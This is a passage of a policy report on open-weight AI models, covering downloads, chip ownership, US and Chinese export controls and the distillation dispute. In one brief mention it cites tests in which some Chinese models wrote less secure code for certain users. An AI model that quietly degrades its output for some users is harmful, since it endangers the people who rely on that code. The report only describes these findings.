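| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

China overtook the United States in downloads of recent models, but more than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups, many of whom repackage other people's work. The largest uploader, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that converts models to run on personal computers, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. Countries that train the original models therefore have more influence over what people use than the table shows.

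Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of all model downloads before late 2022, but their share has since dropped sharply. Download counts leave out the companies' closed products, including ChatGPT, on which OpenAI went on to build most of its business.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how much people use a model. One copy might sit unused on a laptop while another serves every customer of a large bank. Downloaded weights run without any connection to their developer, so a 17.1% Chinese share of downloads does not give Chinese companies control over 17.1% of users, though those users may look to China for the next version.

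### How investors reacted to open releases

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Investors reacted on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The fall removed almost $600 billion from Nvidia's market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Shares in Apple and Meta rose; both companies could use cheap models and did not depend on selling access to their own.

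The fall is poor evidence about the effects of openness itself. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, and investors seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected. A closed model with the same costs might have worried them as much, although outsiders would have had more trouble checking what it could do.

Nvidia's shares recovered and rose much higher. In July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and it passed $5 trillion that October. Chip shares fell again after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, as investors repeated a bet that had already failed once. By 28 October Nvidia's shares were up 15% for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

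This record is consistent with Huang's claim that free models are good for chip makers, but closed laboratories have also been buying huge amounts of computing power. Nvidia's share price cannot show how much of the company's growth comes from open models and how much from closed laboratories. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments depends on continued high income from its closed models. If open models took away that income, some of the orders behind Nvidia's rise could disappear before new demand replaced them.

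K3's release coincided with strong quarters for the companies it supposedly threatened. One good quarter does not refute the analyst's estimate of $314 billion in lost value for Anthropic and OpenAI, because that estimate concerned future profits. Still, Anthropic evidently expected investors to want its shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Existing stockholders planned to sell almost 24 million more.

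The steepest falls in July were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that also publish open models. Customers who have already adopted a free Chinese model can switch to a better one more easily than a company that has built its business around Claude can replace Claude. In the short term, an open release may hurt other open developers most, and most of them are newcomers.

### Who owns the way to the models

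People get little use from a free model unless they can find it, reach a machine that runs it and work with it in a convenient program. In 2026, three companies whose business was not selling open models agreed to buy leading services for finding, running and working with models, one of each kind.

Nvidia announced in September that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, including up to about $1 billion to retain employees. The site hosts more than three million models, and 18 million developers use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

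Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is still pending. US Department of Justice officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture an essential distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries often lead to no action, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Even then, its control would be limited because anyone can copy downloadable models to a rival site, whereas a phone maker that left Google's app store lost apps it had no right to copy. Getting 18 million developers to switch sites would be harder than copying the models.

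The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter on 19 August and completed the purchase on 10 November (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援*, 2026). Stripe did not disclose the price, but the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion (Dina, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, 2026). Months earlier, investors had valued OpenRouter at a reported $1.3 billion (Bloomberg, *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter*).

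OpenRouter can earn its fee whichever model customers choose, so it has some reason to be neutral, and it has promised to keep every model "on equal footing". But when several hosts offer the same open model, its default setting favours the cheaper ones, and a small change to that rule could send billions of tokens to a different company. Stripe already handles payments for many businesses that build on AI, so it can now see what some of them earn from their customers and what they spend on models.

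SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor in mid-August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The purchase gave a seller of AI models control of a program that many developers use to access its competitors' models. OpenAI responded on 28 August by announcing that it would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts and that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms.

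OpenAI let the deadline pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and gives more developers access to its strongest model. The agreement also strengthens protections over how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company has published the details. For three months, developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor did not know whether they would have to change their tools. OpenAI could not have withdrawn an open-weight model like this, but SpaceX could still have removed one from Cursor's menu, and developers who wanted to keep using it would have had to find another program.

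## Who holds the computing power and who can cut it off

A developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, but those people still need hardware to run them. Bostrom assumed that many actors own some hardware and that governments can partly control it. Ownership is now far more concentrated than his assumption suggests. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the US government has more influence than any other government over who may buy the best chips.

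### Where the chips are and who owns them

The world's AI chips have the computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, by Epoch AI's count. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had very little. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch's data on who owns chips and measuring share by the electricity the chips draw. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show that China's share has fallen.

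American and Chinese developers also account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database, as Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Money can still buy more hardware, as Bostrom assumed, but the companies that can spend the most already own the majority of it.

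The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, while Google rents out a large part of its chips and gives its own AI laboratory only some of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI calculated from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly a tenth of Stanford's world total. It concluded that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

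A laboratory that rents computing power can lose access to it when the contract ends, and the cloud company can then rent the machines to a rival or keep them for its own use. The cloud companies depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes.

### Training a model, running it and serving millions

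Hardware limits people in different ways depending on what they want to do with a model. To run one copy, they mainly need enough fast memory to hold the weights. The memory in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. A chip like the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stored some parts at higher precision, and that needs 20. Servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice a buyer would need three servers with 24 chips. This leaves about 360 gigabytes for the model's working memory, which grows with the length and number of conversations.

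Smaller open models need far less. The table applies the same formula to some of them.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Fewest 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 (a laptop is enough) |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 (a good gaming card is enough) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 |
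| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Someone with little money can also run a large model on fewer chips by keeping it in a computer's ordinary memory, but it runs much more slowly.

Serving many people takes more machines. Suppose ten million people each ask K3 ten questions a day and get 500 tokens in reply each time, for a total of 50 billion tokens a day. If a group of 24 chips can write 10,000 tokens a second in total, 58 groups could keep up with perfectly even demand. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, the service needs 174 groups, or about 4,200 chips. The figure of 10,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and a well-run host might do considerably better. Even so, a finance ministry could buy enough chips for its own staff and still have far too few to offer the model to a whole country.

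Training a large AI model takes many chips working together for weeks. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or just under two months, not counting earlier experiments. A government agency can run V3 on five chips, which provide 120 chip-hours a day, about 0.004% of what the final training run took. To train a replacement, the agency would need a large cluster and people who know how to use it.

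### The American rule on remote access

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries. It still seemed legal for those companies to rent time on the same chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

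The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that route. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

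A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, a measure of computing power). The threshold also covers linked data centres that share their work, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips across several sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator may also need a licence if a data centre starts renting to a Chinese company after its chips have arrived. These rules apply to American operators too. A supplier that cannot get enough information about a data centre's customers must assume that the data centre exceeds the threshold.

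The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social network, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. The rule doesn't specify a number of chips, but about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, would reach the threshold, as would about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. The threshold is low compared with the limit in an earlier rule, which the government never enforced. That rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence by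 treating it as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

With 760 H100s, a company could run about 31 copies of K3 on 24 chips each, enough to serve around 1.8 million people on the assumptions above. It could also repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The rule therefore allows modest services and models of the size that was impressive in late 2024, but not a frontier laboratory's main work.

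Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are particularly likely to be smuggled elsewhere. Recipients whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but the rule's summary does not list the country among those added.

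The rule was in force unchanged by early December, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

A court could still narrow the rule. The bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill, so WilmerHale doubts the bureau has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. The bureau also says some earlier rentals broke the 2023 restrictions, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

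### What a government can block after publication

Governments have more direct ways to stop people using a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hospital in Toronto that relied on Fable 5, for example, would have lost access despite doing nothing wrong.

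Nobody can switch off K3 in that way. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because downloading weights does not provide the computing power to run thousands of copies or train a successor. These controls cannot stop a small group that already has three suitable servers, but a company that wants to serve ten million people will probably have to buy or rent chips that need an American licence.

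The controls also affect competition between companies that have nothing to do with China. In Jakarta, an American cloud company can import advanced chips without an individual licence, while an Indonesian rival has to apply for one and wait. Both can download K3 for free, but the American company can expand sooner. The US controls therefore favour an incumbent here, even though the model is open.

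The rule may make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories. If Moonshot rents a large data centre in Malaysia to serve customers there, the data centre needs a licence. If a Malaysian company runs K3 for its own customers on its own machines, it does not seem to be providing computing power to Moonshot. Moonshot can then reach foreign users without controlling any foreign hardware, although the Malaysian company still needs chips and Moonshot has to collect its money through K3's licence terms for large hosts.

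### Where the controls leak

Chip smuggling into China is hard to measure. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* listed an analysis that found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimates that all the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would supply about a million H100s, since each draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Malaysia is only one route, which may explain part of the tenfold difference, but the difference also shows how little outsiders know about the scale of smuggling.

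The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Malaysia has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. Washington depends on such help because it cannot inspect every data centre in Johor itself.

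Before the new rule, Chinese companies could get a lot of computing power remotely, without smuggling anything. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that remote access would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it from Southeast Asia. It forecast that the share would rise to 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

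If the rule took away all of that 24% at once, and China's computing power then grew as fast as the world's, China would make up the loss in less than three months. It would take longer in practice, since a country's computing power will probably grow more slowly if it cannot freely buy or rent the best chips. The rule could therefore do more to slow the growth of China's computing power than to reduce what it has now.

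Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Because Nvidia's output is growing quickly, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China could still concentrate its computing power in a few laboratories.

The US government sometimes relaxes its own controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, and replaced it with case-by-case review. A supplier may ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use in the United States. At that limit, Chinese buyers would get a third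 of the two markets' combined supply. The buyer must also prevent unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

More efficient training makes each chip that gets past export controls more useful. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, but by then DeepSeek had enough to train V3. Having more hardware is still an advantage, because American laboratories can use the same published methods on larger clusters.

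### Whether hardware is the bottleneck now

Chinese laboratories have kept training strong models under the controls. They built K3 and most of the other leading open models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months on average.

That four-month lag is shorter than we would expect if it depended on hardware alone. In Epoch's 2025 figures, the United States had about five times China's computing power. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a fivefold gap equals about 16 months of growth, while a four-month lag equals a gap of only about 1.5-fold.

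Several things could explain the difference. Most computing power does not go to frontier models, so a country with a small total can still devote a lot of it to training. Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. When they do the latter, an American company owns some of the hardware behind their success. They may have more chips than the estimates include, too. Benchmarks could also overstate their models' abilities, as K3's weaker results on hacking and DeepSeek's on very long texts suggest. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much each factor contributes.

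Better data and methods can replace a lot of hardware. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scores about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI attributes this to more careful selection and cleaning of data. A ministry that needs only what those benchmarks measure could run OLMo on one chip.

Spending plans, however, suggest that the companies buying computing power do not expect clever algorithms to make most of it unnecessary. Cloud companies plan to invest $725 billion in a year, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mainly to computing power. They may be wrong, and some of that money is for serving customers rather than for training. The sums are still strong evidence that the best-informed buyers consider hardware scarce.

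Hardware and the quality of data and methods therefore both seem to limit AI developers today, and their relative importance depends on the task. Hardware clearly limits how many people a developer can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, because these depend on memory and speed. It probably also limits who can train the next frontier model, though the Chinese results make this less certain. Data and methods seem to matter at least as much as hardware for the quality of a single answer to an ordinary question.

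It is hard to say whether a single undiscovered idea could suddenly make existing machines far more capable. The machines for such a jump already exist, since frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Whoever had the idea would probably still have to rent machines from one of the five companies that own 71% of that computing power.

The new rule may provide better evidence about how much training depends on hardware. If Chinese laboratories lose access to large foreign data centres after February 2027 and fall further behind over the following year, hardware matters more than their recent models suggest. If they stay about four months behind, either software can make up for a lot of missing hardware or the chips are still reaching them.

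## How the United States and China have treated open models

The US government's limits on chips suggest that it considers hardware decisive. The US and Chinese governments have also had to decide how to treat the models themselves, and their choices give some idea of whom they expect openness to benefit. This evidence is limited because officials can misjudge a technology, and ministries in the same government disagree. A restriction can also have several motives at once, such as fear of rivals, fear of hackers and a wish for something to trade away in negotiations. A government that does nothing may approve of open models or merely lack a workable way to restrict them.

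### Why a challenger gives its models away

Chinese AI companies started behind the American leaders and needed foreign users to trust them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights and model designs earned that trust. A hospital that would not send patient records to a server in Beijing, for example, can run a Chinese model on its own machines. The companies gave up revenue in exchange for worldwide use and well-known brands.

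American export controls on chips make this exchange more attractive. A developer short of chips could not serve the whole world through a paid interface, but if it publishes its weights, foreign hosts can run the model on their own machines. Such a developer also has few sales to lose. Suppose customers order 100 million jobs a year at $1 each, and a challenger has enough chips for 5 million of them while the leader handles the rest. If the challenger publishes its weights and competition halves the price, the challenger loses $2.5 million and the leader loses $47.5 million. With enough chips for half of the jobs, the challenger would lose as much as the leader. Export controls that keep a company small therefore also reduce the revenue it loses when it drives down its rivals' prices.

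Chinese models can cost much less to use than American ones. In July 2026 The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* compared average costs per job in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable cost $2.75, Kimi K3 $0.95 and DeepSeek's most capable model $0.04. Developers of open models also face price competition from other companies that host their models. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

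Wide use can also set standards, because engineers who have built tools around Qwen can adopt the next version more easily than an unfamiliar model. A company would want all these benefits without any instruction from Beijing, so the releases alone are weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

### What Beijing has supported and required

China's government has supported the country's AI developers. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, China's leaders invited leading AI developers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes China's strong position in open models partly to state subsidies.

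Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced its K3 model, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China set up to spread its AI abroad. Other parts of the Chinese state are more cautious. The planning ministry wants companies that share open-source AI to have compliance procedures, and technical standards officials have started work on rules for publishing and reusing open models.

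Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies that offer generative AI to people in China to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Developers train their models to comply, and the weights they release retain the effects of that training. But the rules don't apply to users abroad, who can undo those effects by retraining the models. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

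Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tends to use technology for growth when it feels technologically weak and to reassert control when it feels strong. In 2025 its confidence in AI favored control, but its struggling economy favored growth. These two factors had not conflicted since 2017, so Beijing's next move was hard to predict.

### From talks about limits to a draft rule

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both closed and more open models, and the limits might apply only to future models, according to the passages quoted in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The government already had the power to limit open releases, and Transpacifica inferred from its inaction that officials did not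 consider the security risks serious enough to use it. Officials may instead have thought the risks were serious but outweighed by the benefits of worldwide adoption.

On 16 October the ministry, together with the science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Exporters of a large model's weights, source code or design would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

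- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model met the first condition in October, because the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models met the second, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will follow, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third condition is vague, because the draft does not name a ranking body and counts measures as different as safety and training efficiency.

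If a model meets one of these conditions, its treatment depends on how it reaches foreign users. The table follows the ministry's explanations as reported in The Straits Times and in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. The last column is an inference from who would hold the weights.

| Route to foreign users | Treatment in the draft | Who could end access later |
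|---|---|---|
| App, website or paid interface | No control | The Chinese developer |
| Weights already published | No control | Nobody, for existing copies |
| Weights newly published | Licence, possibly automatic | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Chinese provider's own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | The Chinese provider |
| Foreign company's data centre | Licence | The foreign host, or the developer if their contract allows |

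The first route, which leaves a Chinese company in charge, has no controls, while new transfers of weights need a licence. The licence requirement suggests that Beijing sees some risk in free weights abroad, and its promise of automatic approval suggests that it also sees some benefit. It seems to want foreigners to keep using Chinese models while gaining the power to stop a particular release. Thorbecke reaches a similar conclusion in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. ChinaTalk adds that Beijing has lately used the catalogue mostly for technologies such as rare-earth processing, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

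The ministry gives security as its reason. Its spokesperson warned that people outside any government could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and promised that open-source exports could go ahead after registration (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who finds it unclear how registration will work and expects that the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

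China has not adopted a ban on foreign downloads. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin still described the scope of the new controls as unsettled. One part took effect on 16 October and requires exporters of any listed technology to register with the ministry beforehand, even if the export had already begun. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) says in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that this covers licensing a model's weights to a foreign user, and stresses that registration is not the same as a licence. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk also notes that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration duty. The government will therefore learn what companies plan to export before it decides what to restrict.

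Some developers became more cautious that autumn. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. The draft rule may have contributed, but it cannot be the only cause. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and Z.AI held security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The draft could also have the opposite effect, according to ChinaTalk, because it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule applies.

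### Washington promotes its own open models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American developers to publish open models. It argued that such models could become global standards in business and research, which would give them geostrategic value. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It also called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions.

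A year later, most developers who built on open models started from Chinese ones. The Economist reported in July 2026 that some American officials wanted to put the makers of these models on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using the models. But the government had already given companies a reason to try them when its June order to keep foreigners off Anthropic's newest models made Fable unavailable worldwide for three weeks. In response, many firms examined how much they depended on a single laboratory. On OpenRouter, use of the leading Chinese laboratories' models tripled in June, while use of the leading American ones rose by two-thirds. The suspension is one possible cause, and another is the strong new model that Z.AI released the same month.

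Opponents of a ban argued that it would hurt the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it argues raised prices at home while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. It also reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's closed models to help analyse the attack. Their safeguards blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face used a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead. This is one case, and a closed developer could fix the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders.

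Congress took up a milder measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill moved forward on 1 September, but both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards.

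In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by The Straits Times). Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

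The Trump administration is considering a plan to make US firms disclose their use of Chinese AI. The plan would cover companies like Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses the Chinese model Qwen. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models, all open and all run by approved providers based in the United States (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). If Airbnb disclosed only that it uses Chinese AI, customers would not know whether their messages are sent to the United States or China.

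Two Republican House committee chairs are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The executive branch has been less consistent. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

These measures suggest that American officials expect a model to extend the influence of its developer's country. Alibaba no longer controls a copy of its model on an American server, but the copy keeps the values and any security flaws from its training. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. The company that uses the copy may also come to rely on Alibaba for the next version.

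### Who signed the July letter and what they sell

The main defence of open weights came from industry. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The table groups these organisations by their main business.

| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services and business computing | Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft, IBM |
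| AI models, at least some of them open-weight | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Software and services that can run on other companies' models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Advertising | Meta |
| Sites for sharing or comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Non-profit work and campaigning | American Innovators Network, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
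| Minerals | Mariana Minerals |

Eleven of the 25 signatories sell hardware, cloud services or software that becomes more attractive when models are cheap. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has interests on both sides. The prospect of profit explains why some very large incumbents campaign for a policy that they present as good for competition, but it does not make the signatories' arguments wrong.

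The letter's signatories ask policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest public money in shared data sets, tools and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not mention China, but avoiding such restrictions would protect American companies' access to Chinese models as well as their freedom to publish their own. The signatories concede that nobody can control a model's weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. The first argument holds only where defenders have the resources to protect against attacks, as they do for software faults that one patch can fix.

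Google and OpenAI signed the letter later. Both already publish smaller open-weight models alongside their closed ones, so by signing they defended something they already do. Anthropic did not sign and publishes no weights.

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, only to selected organisations for defensive work, saying it was concerned about how well the model could find and exploit software faults. It could not have limited access in this way if it had published the weights. But Anthropic also has a commercial motive, since free substitutes threaten its income more directly than Google's. Both are reasons not to sign the letter, so Anthropic's absence from it does not show which mattered more.

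### The dispute over distillation

The letter also takes a position on distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. American officials say Chinese companies have done this to closed American models without permission. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then raised the matter with other governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of such theft. The FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

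A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American claims "utterly groundless" on 24 April and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). By November the United States had not punished any Chinese AI company over these claims.

Even if the two sides agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about what counts as theft. The July letter calls distillation a widely used way to improve and test models, and asks governments to pursue unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules instead of restricting the technique. Opening false accounts in breach of a supplier's terms is different from training on answers a company was allowed to use. Outsiders have difficulty telling which happened, because a finished model does not contain a copy of the other model's files, and similar answers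 may also come from text that both developers found on the public web.

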